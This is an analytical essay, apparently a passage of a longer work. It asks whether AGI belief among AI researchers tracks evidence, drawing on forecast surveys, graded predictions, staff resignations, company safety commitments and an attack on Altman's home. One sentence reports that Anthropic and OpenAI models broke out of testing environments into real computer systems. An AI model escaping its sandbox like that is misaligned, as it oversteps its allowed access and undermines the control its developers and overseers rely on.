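The study must keep following people after they leave the company, to avoid the mistake of tracking only those who stay. It also needs comparison groups. The best would be people who turned down an offer from the same company, because they resemble those who accepted but have different colleagues and no shares. Staff at an ordinary software company would show how much employees at any company come to talk like their employer.

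The timing of changes in people's estimates could then separate the explanations. If people are learning, their estimates should jump after internal results and fall after failures, and those who turned the job down should catch up when the company publishes. If colleagues matter most, estimates should move when people change teams. If financial interest matters most, estimates should move around share sales, particularly since the company, not the employees, chooses when to hold them. The researchers could detect growing candour by having everyone answer anonymously and face to face. If the spoken answers become bolder over the years while the anonymous ones stay level, people have become franker, not more convinced. If turnover explains everything, the company's average will rise while each person's answers stay level.

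AI companies would be reluctant to allow this. French-Owen could not tell outsiders what he was working on, and a company is unlikely to want its staff to report the dates of its breakthroughs. But OpenAI may already have some of the data. By 2019 its staff were voting every year on when AGI would arrive. If the company kept the ballots and they had names on them, someone could look up how the 2019 voters voted in later years, and compare those who stayed with those who were about to leave.

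## 2016 to 2026: what surveys and forecasts show about belief

Some critics think that belief in AGI cannot respond to evidence at all. *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025) calls a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality". Heaven had reported on AI for more than a decade and had watched the idea of AGI spread from the fringe of the field to its centre. Karen Hao said in interviews that year that conviction about AGI rests purely on belief. If these critics are right, forecasts should stay much the same whatever the machines do. Researchers have collected forecasts since 2016, and by the end of 2026 many of them could be checked against events.

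### Could anything refute it?

Heaven's essay quotes Shannon Vallor, who studies the ethics of technology at the University of Edinburgh. She told him that computers and the internet already existed when people called them the future, whereas AGI does not exist. Heaven also spoke to Jeremy Cohen, an anthropologist of religion. HOLO's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue* (2025) reprints Cohen's remark that "magical thinking" about AGI resembles the religious ideas in today's conspiracy theories. But Cohen was talking about the popular imagination, which may have little to do with what engineers believe.

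The critics' argument starts from the lack of an agreed definition. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* contrasts OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI by economically valuable work, with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who says he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition". Microsoft and OpenAI once agreed to test for AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. Without an agreed definition, nobody can show that AGI has failed to arrive. Believers can also move the date, so that when 2027 passes they say 2030. No missed date can refute the claim that AGI will come eventually, because it could still come later.

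All of this is true of the statement "AGI is coming" on its own, though the vague definition equally protects a sceptic who says AGI will never come. Vallor's contrast is largely inconclusive, because in 1900 nobody had built an aeroplane or a perpetual motion machine, and it was reasonable to expect only the aeroplane.

Thousands of people have now made their beliefs about AI testable by attaching a number and a date to events that other people can check.

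### What AI researchers expected

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, and her colleagues ran the largest surveys. They asked people who had published at leading AI conferences when machines, without human help, would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They separately asked when every occupation would be fully automatable. The dates below are those by which each outcome had a 50% chance in the combined forecast.

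| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which surveyed researchers expected AI to be able to do every task barely moved between 2016 and 2022. It then came forward by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023, as OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The researchers appear to have been responding to evidence, though fashion may explain some of the change, since enthusiasm for ChatGPT was widespread that year. Different people also answered each survey, and only about 15 per cent of those invited in 2023 replied.

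The gap between the two columns is stranger than the change between the rows. In 2023 the researchers put the two milestones 69 years apart, even though a machine that can do every task can do every job, since jobs consist of tasks. Grace and her colleagues also asked some people for the year by which the chance would reach 50 per cent, and others for the chance within a fixed number of years. The second form produced later dates. People with a firm creed about AGI would not give answers that depended so much on wording. Most of these researchers probably had no settled view about the date and worked one out when asked.

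AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, highlights their forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem as important as the Millennium problems, seven famous questions for which an American institute offers a million dollars each. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations that describe flowing fluids, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. That November, AI proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The median forecast was therefore about 28 years too late.

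### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its employees and American adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 per cent of employees and 39 per cent of adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the employees thought AI could do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers.

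The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about how fast it would improve. According to a detailed Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박, 2026), both groups estimated when AI would do each of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to Nobel-level science, as well as a skilled professional. On this question the staff did not exaggerate AI's current abilities, though one would expect them to exaggerate both current and future abilities if devotion to AGI distorted their judgement.

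They may also have had different evidence. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) were working six hours at the company for every hour an employee worked. Among adults who used AI at work, 26 per cent told Anthropic that it cut a task to a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 59 per cent of Anthropic staff.

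People sometimes misjudge how much AI helps them work. In a trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved greatly since. Besides collecting impressions, Wilmers and colleagues followed individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. So the staff, unlike most Americans, had seen a real change in their own work.

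Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work predicted higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic's employees expect a painless paradise. Their answers do, however, imply extraordinary economic growth. When the researchers fed each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median growth in American output for 2030 was 17.1 per cent for staff and 5.4 per cent for the public. Perhaps few employees would have named 17 per cent if asked directly.

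### What the 91 per cent leaves out

The staff figure comes from the 1,334 people who chose to answer an internal poll. Employees who find questions about the future of AI exciting may have been more likely to answer, while those tired of the company's forecasts may have ignored the email. This is called non-response bias. Sacher and colleagues did not weight the staff sample, and weighting can't easily remove this bias because nobody knows what the employees who didn't reply think. Some who did reply may also have given the answer they thought someone at an AI company should give, which is called response bias.

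The gap would close only if the employees who did not answer held very different views from those who did. If only half the staff answered, and only half of the rest expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, the true figure would be about 70 per cent, still far above 39 per cent.

The figure for the public also has problems. Morning Consult, the polling company, drew its 10,980 adults from people who had signed up to take surveys online, and weighted them to match the population. Between 12 and 21 per cent of these adults, depending on the question, answered "don't know", and the researchers left those answers out. Staff could skip a question but could not answer "don't know". If we count the undecided adults as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery, the 39 per cent falls to between 31 and 34 per cent.

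Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in late September, and the share expecting such a discovery rose from 39 to 44 per cent. The samples are large enough that the rise is probably not due to chance, and there was dramatic news about AI that month. Belief in rapid progress can evidently spread among people outside AI companies.

Nobody has published a second round of the staff survey, so it cannot show whether insiders' conviction grows, as Hao claims. The result could be 91 per cent whether employees were already certain when hired or became certain at work.

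### A panel that answers twice

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has come closer to measuring change in individuals. In June 2025 it launched a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who answer new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines superforecasters mainly as people who came in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Most of the tournament's questions were about world politics, so they had shown good judgement before anyone asked them about AI.

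In the panel's first survey, members estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is comparable to agriculture, and level 10 to the rise of human beings. The institute repeated the question in April and May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

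The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed. The panel as a whole became slightly more impressed by AI during a period in which AI improved a great deal. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15 per cent moved up by more than one level and 11 per cent moved down by more than one. A reporter who knew only people from the 15 per cent would conclude that conviction was deepening.

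The institute also asked when AGI would arrive, defining it more strictly than most people do. A commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

The 2050 estimate, which newspapers will tend to quote alone, assumes that AGI arrives this century. The median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. Multiplying this by the even chance of AGI by 2050 suggests an overall chance of about 40 per cent by that year, with AGI becoming more likely than not in the later 2050s. The spread is also wide. On the same assumption, experts gave a one-in-four chance of AGI by 2039 and a one-in-four chance that it would come after 2065. Someone with these expectations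 is neither a believer nor a sceptic in the sense that Heaven's argument depends on.

In *Introducing LEAP*, the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, including AI that writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes any software engineer. The institute revised its report after readers objected that panellists had answered a different question, about how many of their fellow members would eventually pick that scenario as the best match for events. Members had only three scenarios to choose from, so they might pick "rapid" as the closest even if events didn't fully match it.

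### How the forecasts fared

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career service 80,000 Hours, reviewed eighteen months of AI forecasts. He had an interest in the outcome, having argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. He found that almost everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic, and anyone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have predicted well.

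Todd also underestimated progress, though he was more bullish than most of the institute's panel. He predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models had reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He had expected 97 per cent in 2030. He also gave only a 7 per cent chance that AI would solve a major open problem by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted such results in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, the psychologist who accuses Altman of hype, had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

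Todd blames part of his error on treating exponential progress as linear. When a test score doubles at a steady rate, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent takes as long as a rise from 10 to 20. A forecaster who sees a model gain two points in one year and expects two more the next will fall further behind each year. In early 2025, Todd also could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he assumed a rate between the old and the new.

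Earlier forecasts had also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the institute held a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The experts gave AI an 8.6 per cent chance of performing at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3 per cent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached that level in July 2025. The 2026 panel predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, four times out of five, software tasks that take a skilled person between three and four hours. METR had already measured one model at three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

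The optimists fare worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that tracks prominent predictions. By August 2026 it had settled five, and only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal had come true on time. The four misses were Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025.

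These two records conflict less than they seem to. The website counts a prediction as a miss whether it comes true eight months late or never, and it picks the most prominent predictions, which tend to be extreme. The agents Altman predicted were in wide use by the following summer, at least at Anthropic. Hinton's prediction about radiologists failed by either method, since hospitals still employ them a decade after he said that training them should stop.

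The boldest predictions have not yet been settled. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei's prediction from early 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and Musk's prediction that it would certainly exceed all of humanity combined by 2030. Amodei's prediction can be checked by the end of 2027.

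Eighteen months is a short period, and AI progressed unusually fast during it. A similar exercise in a slower period might have favoured the superforecasters. Most forecasters, including Todd and the cautious ones, expected no large effect on employment or national output by now, and Todd finds that there hasn't been one. But a sceptic who attributes belief in rapid progress to faith has to explain why the believers forecast capabilities more accurately than the superforecasters, who were chosen for their good judgement.

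### People who changed their dates

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes AI automating its own development during 2027 and soon becoming superintelligent. Critics who compare belief in AGI to religion could cite it as a clear example of a prophecy with a date.

The *AI 2027* team has since moved its dates in both directions. In December 2025 it released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its earlier model had, chiefly because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, the leap to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and the middle of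 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75 per cent in July, after more data had come in. Unlike Kurzweil, who had marked most of his own predictions correct, they reported that theirs had been too fast.

The forecasters also define what they are forecasting. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines one milestone, the Automated Coder, as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Outsiders might find it hard to tell whether that condition has been met, but the definition excludes many AI systems. The update moved the forecast dates slightly earlier.

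The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, made a much larger revision. All the forecasters now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed things down. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. Their main reason for the change was an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. Outsiders can't easily check such an estimate, which is a weakness. But the forecast can be tested within about a year, and people who wanted to protect a belief from refutation would have chosen a later date.

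Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, started out expecting a longer wait for AGI than many of his guests did. In June 2025 he explained that this was because language models could not learn on the job as a new employee does, and he saw no quick way to fix that. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. But on 13 November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, which is publicly documented.

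Ege Erdil saw the same results but changed his forecast much less. In a 2025 essay, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, he argued that AI still lacked many abilities that people find easy, and that research depends on computing power and experiments as well as clever researchers. At the time, he expected all remote work to be automated in about 2045. In a debate that Patel hosted on 27 November 2026, he gave a median of 2040 for full automation, and about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. If the two milestones are comparable, his forecast moved about five years earlier.

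Patel and Erdil disagree about how much can be inferred from mathematics about other fields. Someone who expects the same methods to work on biology and management should revise their forecast a great deal after a famous proof, while someone who thinks mathematics is unusually easy for machines, because they can check proofs entirely on a computer, can revise less without ignoring the evidence. However, three prominent forecasters are not a representative sample, and people who publish their revisions are probably more willing than most to change their minds.

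### What the results of 2026 settle

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The next day, the proof was certified by the community behind Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. If OpenAI's solution to Navier–Stokes holds up, AI will have solved two Millennium problems in three months. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

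These results refute the claim that belief in rapid progress has no basis in evidence. "Unmoored from reality" was a poor description of people who extrapolated from measured gains and mostly predicted too little progress. Heaven could still fairly write in 2025 that a machine able to do everything did not exist, and one that meets the institute's definition of AGI may still not exist. The charge that believers keep moving their dates is similarly weak against forecasters who publish them. Unlike William Miller, who found a new date after the old one had passed, these forecasters moved theirs beforehand, sometimes later and sometimes earlier, and most of them gave reasons.

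The charge is stronger against people who never say what they mean by AGI. OpenAI's leaders can declare it achieved, call it a vague term and go on promising it, and no test score will show that they were wrong. The fault is in how they talk about AGI, and their employees may still hold quite precise beliefs.

AI's success with proofs is much weaker evidence for the grander hopes. A laboratory can check a million attempted proofs overnight, but a drug that slows ageing needs years of human trials because its effects take years to observe. Anyone who expects AI to abolish disease must assume that it can shorten those trials or do without them, and proving the Riemann hypothesis would not show that it can. Immortality through uploading also depends on Moravec's view that a copied mind is the same person, which no experiment can confirm.

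The fear about extinction is that a capable machine will pursue aims its makers did not intend and that nobody will be able to stop it. A machine that proves theorems has shown only that it is capable. In the 2023 survey of researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put it at 10 per cent or more. These are guesses about an event with no precedent, so they cannot be scored as Todd scored FrontierMath.

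Argument has done little to narrow the differences. In the 2022 tournament, the institute had experts and superforecasters spend months trying to persuade one another and offered money to those who did it well. At the end, the median AI expert still gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. It seems more likely that neither side had evidence strong enough to persuade the other than that either was being stubborn. This lack of strong evidence is also why the success of the optimists' forecasts about mathematics should not make anyone much more confident in their forecasts about human extinction.

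Economic growth is the closest thing to a test of the belief that AI will bring abundance. If American output grows by close to 17 per cent in 2030, Anthropic's staff will have been right about AI's effect on the economy, a much larger matter than a benchmark result. If output grows by the usual 2 or 3 per cent while AI continues to solve famous problems, they will have been right about AI's capabilities but wrong about its economic effects.

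## 2023 to 2026: what people did because of their beliefs

People seldom give up a career or a fortune for a belief they only pretend to hold, so these sacrifices are stronger evidence of sincerity than a forecast or a frightening remark to a reporter, which requires giving up very little.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes an Anthropic job interview question that tests devotion. According to a post on Blind, a website where people discuss employers anonymously, the interviewer asked whether the candidate would be happy if the company's shares fell to zero. The candidate said no, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. But a candidate gives up nothing by saying yes, and might get the job for it. Fortune (2026) reported that some candidates were spending more than $4,000 on coaching, which the founder of a coaching firm thought sensible when a salary could rise by $200,000. A well-coached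 candidate would know to say yes even with no interest in the mission.

### What a sacrifice can show

An action is evidence of a belief if people without that belief would be unlikely to take it. Scholars of religion reason the same way. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2009 that people tend to adopt a belief when they see others make sacrifices for it that a pretender would not make, as martyrs do. Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler (2003) compared 83 nineteenth-century American communes and found that religious communes lasted longer when they required more sacrifices of their members, such as giving up alcohol or contact with outsiders, but secular communes did not.

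Sacrifice tied the members of those communes to the group. The people who made the best-known sacrifices over AGI left a company and criticised it, so they look more like whistleblowers than members of a religious order.

A sacrifice shows that someone is sincere, but not that they are right, or even sure. An engineer who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that her work will help kill everyone might well resign, even if she expects that things will probably turn out fine.

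The test fails when acting on a belief also pays well. A researcher who joined Anthropic in 2026 because she expected AGI soon made the same choice as one who joined for the shares. When SpaceX went public, about 400 current and former employees held stakes worth more than $100 million each, according to Fortune, and people at AI companies could hope for something similar. The letter that OpenAI's staff signed in November 2023 is ambiguous for the same reason.

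### Leaving OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly around the time of AGI. The company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. The New York Times valued his shares at about $1.7 million, and he wrote on LessWrong that they made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

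In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about them. OpenAI withdrew the threat, so Kokotajlo kept his shares. His refusal is still just as strong as evidence, because he expected to lose them when he refused. Someone with no opinion about AGI might also refuse a gag on principle, but few people would give up 85 per cent of their wealth to do so.

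OpenAI's exit terms also bear on whether it was organised like a sect. How much a person loses by leaving is among the better signs of a group's power over its members, and few employers threaten to take back shares that staff have earned. But OpenAI was punishing criticism, so an employee who no longer believed in AGI could have kept everything by leaving quietly.

Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI had left. Most of them probably gave up less than he had been willing to. Jan Leike joined Anthropic within a month of leaving, and by September Ilya Sutskever had raised $1 billion for a new company, Safe Superintelligence. Both lost their influence over the leading AI company of the time, but they still had good incomes and kept working on the technology they feared. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, left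 that autumn without citing safety and founded a start-up. A count of departures therefore includes people who left out of ordinary ambition as well as people who left in protest.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, resigned in October 2024 after six years there. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other laboratory was ready for AGI, and neither was the world. But he left on friendly terms and thought it worthwhile for others to stay. He left mainly to publish more freely and be more independent, which are common reasons for academics to change jobs.

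Two months later Brundage bet Gary Marcus, the psychologist and critic of AI hype, that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten very demanding tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if it can't, Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds Brundage breaks even only if his chance of winning is about 91 per cent, which makes the bet a more exact measure of his conviction. But the sums are small enough that either man might have accepted poor odds for the sake of the argument.

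### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In posts on X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Five days later, the first post had 169 million views, compared with 6 million for Leike's resignation in 2024, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

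Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. TechSpot (2026) dates his move to July, which would make his stay shorter. Either way, he left with none of the shares, shortly before a stock-market listing that Nolan reported could value the company at nearly $2 trillion. He has not published the size of his grant, so the value of what he gave up is not publicly known. He kept his OpenAI shares, which might lose value if governments acted on his warning.

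Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether. If he keeps to that, he has given up far more in future pay than he lost by leaving two months before he was due to receive shares. Losing the shares alone would be a modest sacrifice for someone who could easily get a similar job elsewhere.

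Coxon also gained attention. Gizmodo (2026) called him an overnight sensation and noted that he had given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted. paddo replies, fairly, that anyone who leaves with a message will arrange for people to hear it. The journalist Taylor Lorenz made a more serious complaint, which Fortune (2026) took up, that Coxon had offered no "actual proof and receipts" of negligence. Coxon himself told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety but feared it would cut corners later under the pressure to race. His resignation is therefore good evidence of what he expects, but it adds little to what outsiders know about Anthropic's conduct.

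Coxon also posted about his colleagues, writing that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he hears the same people "express fear privately", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He told the BBC that staff were "genuinely frightened", according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). Coxon reports that executives are more alarming in private than in public, which is the opposite of what we would expect if talk of extinction were mainly a way to make the product sound powerful.

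He is one witness and named nobody, but two people still at Anthropic largely confirmed what he had written about belief. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science research, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both wrote this while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave staff good reason to keep investors calm.

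Marks's remark resembles Hao's claim that conviction grows with time, and the same alternative explanations apply. Anthropic may also promote the people who worry most.

### The argument for building it first

People who think that AI might kill everyone need a reason to go on building it. Coxon gave Anthropic's reason in a sentence that TechSpot reprints: its staff expect every rival to be more reckless, and conclude that they "must do it themselves, despite the risk". Spelled out, the argument runs:

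1. Somebody will build AGI soon, whatever any one company does.
2. Whoever builds it first will have a large influence on how safe it is.
3. We would be more careful than the others.
4. So we should try to build it first.

The argument that a careful company should join the race doesn't require faith at any step, and its conclusion can be correct. Whether it is depends on how much an extra competitor hurries the others. Suppose that a careless company alone has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful company enters with an even chance of winning, but the race makes both companies rush. If the risk is then 10 per cent when the careful company wins and 25 per cent when the careless one does, the overall risk falls to 17.5 per cent. If rushing is more dangerous and those figures are 15 and 30 per cent, the overall risk rises to 22.5 per cent, and everybody would have been safer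 if the careful company had stayed out.

Nobody knows the real figures, and the people who estimate them benefit from one particular answer. The third step is especially convenient. Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they didn't trust Altman with it. Each new company thought it was the careful one and gave the others another rival to fear, which made the first step truer. Coxon told Mills that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China can help justify pressing ahead. According to Nolan, Marks said that companies continue partly because of commercial pressure and partly because they fear less responsible competitors.

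Stanciuc treats Coxon's departure and Hubinger's decision to stay as two answers to one dilemma. Their jobs explain much of the difference, and people who agree on the risk can still be right to make opposite choices. Coxon's work made models more capable, so by his own reasoning, doing it well added to the danger. Hubinger tries to make models safe, so if he resigned, the models would arrive at about the same time with one fewer person working on their safety.

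Joe Carlsmith made a choice like Hubinger's. He had worked for nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, where his research included a long report on power-seeking AI systems. In 2022 he put the chance that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10 per cent. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he would help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. He had worried about AI for years before Anthropic paid him, so the salary can't have caused the worry, but it could have made him more willing to believe that he could best act on it inside the company.

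### Anthropic's promises

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, whether or not its competitors stopped. In February 2026 it dropped this commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping would not help anyone if rivals carried on. His reasoning follows from the argument for building AGI first. Critics answered that a promise to stop is useful only if the company keeps it when stopping is inconvenient. Two months later, OpenAI's new principles left out its most demanding promise, which was to help a rival that was close to AGI.

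The companies continued to express concern. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it would "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused some tests that summer, after their models broke out of testing environments and into real computer systems. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post in favour of slowing down. That week, as Nolan reports, OpenAI told journalists it had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

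A person can want a rule that binds everybody and decline to follow it alone without being a hypocrite, just as people who favour higher taxes rarely pay extra voluntarily. By July, more than 1,300 employees of the leading laboratories had signed a letter asking for the tools to slow automated AI development deliberately. Signing required little sacrifice, so the letter is evidence that the view was common among insiders, but not of how much any of them would give up for it.

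Dario Amodei told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," but he proposed a different remedy. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, whereas Amodei had just said in a published essay that pacing did "not mean halting model training or technical progress". paddo wrote that Amodei had lost nothing by agreeing with Coxon.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers complained that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and they cited the promise it had dropped in February. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists,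 so they can't all have signed for the same reason.

Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Because the leading models change every few weeks, these decisions could lose the company customers. A firm that cared only about sales would have had little reason to make them, except to answer its critics.

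The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, and its competitors had not committed to a delay. The delay is therefore weak evidence that one company can do much about the danger, though it is fair evidence that Amodei means what he says about risk.

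### Savings, children and long hours

Reporters have found people whose beliefs about the end of the world affect their private lives. Nate Soares, who runs Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told the same reporter that he expects everything to be automated by the time he could draw a pension, if people still exist. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that he wondered about humanity's survival when he thought about where to raise a family and how much to save. *Forbes* interviewed a student who had left MIT because she feared that AGI might kill her before she could graduate.

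Most of these forecasts are not certain enough to justify saving nothing. Suppose a worker would normally save 20 per cent of her pay, a quarter as much as she spends. In a simple textbook model, where an extra dollar matters less the more she has, she should reduce her ratio of savings to spending in proportion to the chance that the savings will be useless. If she puts that chance at 10 per cent, she should still save about 18 per cent of her pay. At 50 per cent she should save 11 per cent, and even at 90 per cent she should save a little. Soares's behaviour is roughly consistent with his belief that extinction is very likely. Someone who shared Hubinger's estimate of 10 per cent and cancelled her pension would be overreacting, unless she also expected AI to make everyone rich.

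The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish looked for such behaviour in financial markets in 2023. People who expect either extinction or enormous wealth have less reason to save, so long-term interest rates should rise if many investors expect either soon. The economists found that rates were too low to suggest that many did. This is evidence about investors in general, not about the few thousand people in AI companies.

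The anecdotes about having children are mixed. Altman became a father in 2025, and Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has written fondly about his twins. Long hours, like French-Owen's at OpenAI, are more common but harder to interpret, because lawyers and bankers also work them without expecting the singularity. In 2025, Sergey Brin told Google staff working on AI that 60 hours a week was the sweet spot.

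No survey seems to compare the savings, families or working hours of AI insiders with those of similar people in other jobs, so this evidence is anecdotal. Reporters also have an obvious reason to choose unusual cases, such as a man without a pension, over ordinary ones, such as a colleague with a mortgage.

### The attack on Altman's home

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's house in San Francisco, but nobody was hurt. Police soon arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's offices, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. Prosecutors allege he was carrying a document that warned of human extinction from AI and called for violence against the people who run AI companies. His lawyer said he had been in an acute mental health crisis.

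The man had taken part in an online chat run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI. PauseAI and other AI safety advocates condemned the attack.

Even if the prosecutors are right about the motive, one case is very weak evidence about a community. Many AI researchers consider extinction a serious possibility, and thousands of people outside the field share the worry. Testing whether the belief makes people violent would require comparing the rate of attacks among everyone who holds it with the rate among similar people who don't. A person in a crisis may also fixate on whatever danger is in the news, in which case the belief might explain only his choice of target.

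Violence doesn't follow from the belief either. Killing an executive would be murder, and it would not stop AI development, because several companies in at least two countries are building AI. It would also discredit everyone trying to persuade governments to act. Yudkowsky, who expects extinction more firmly than almost anyone, has argued for years that such attacks would save nobody.

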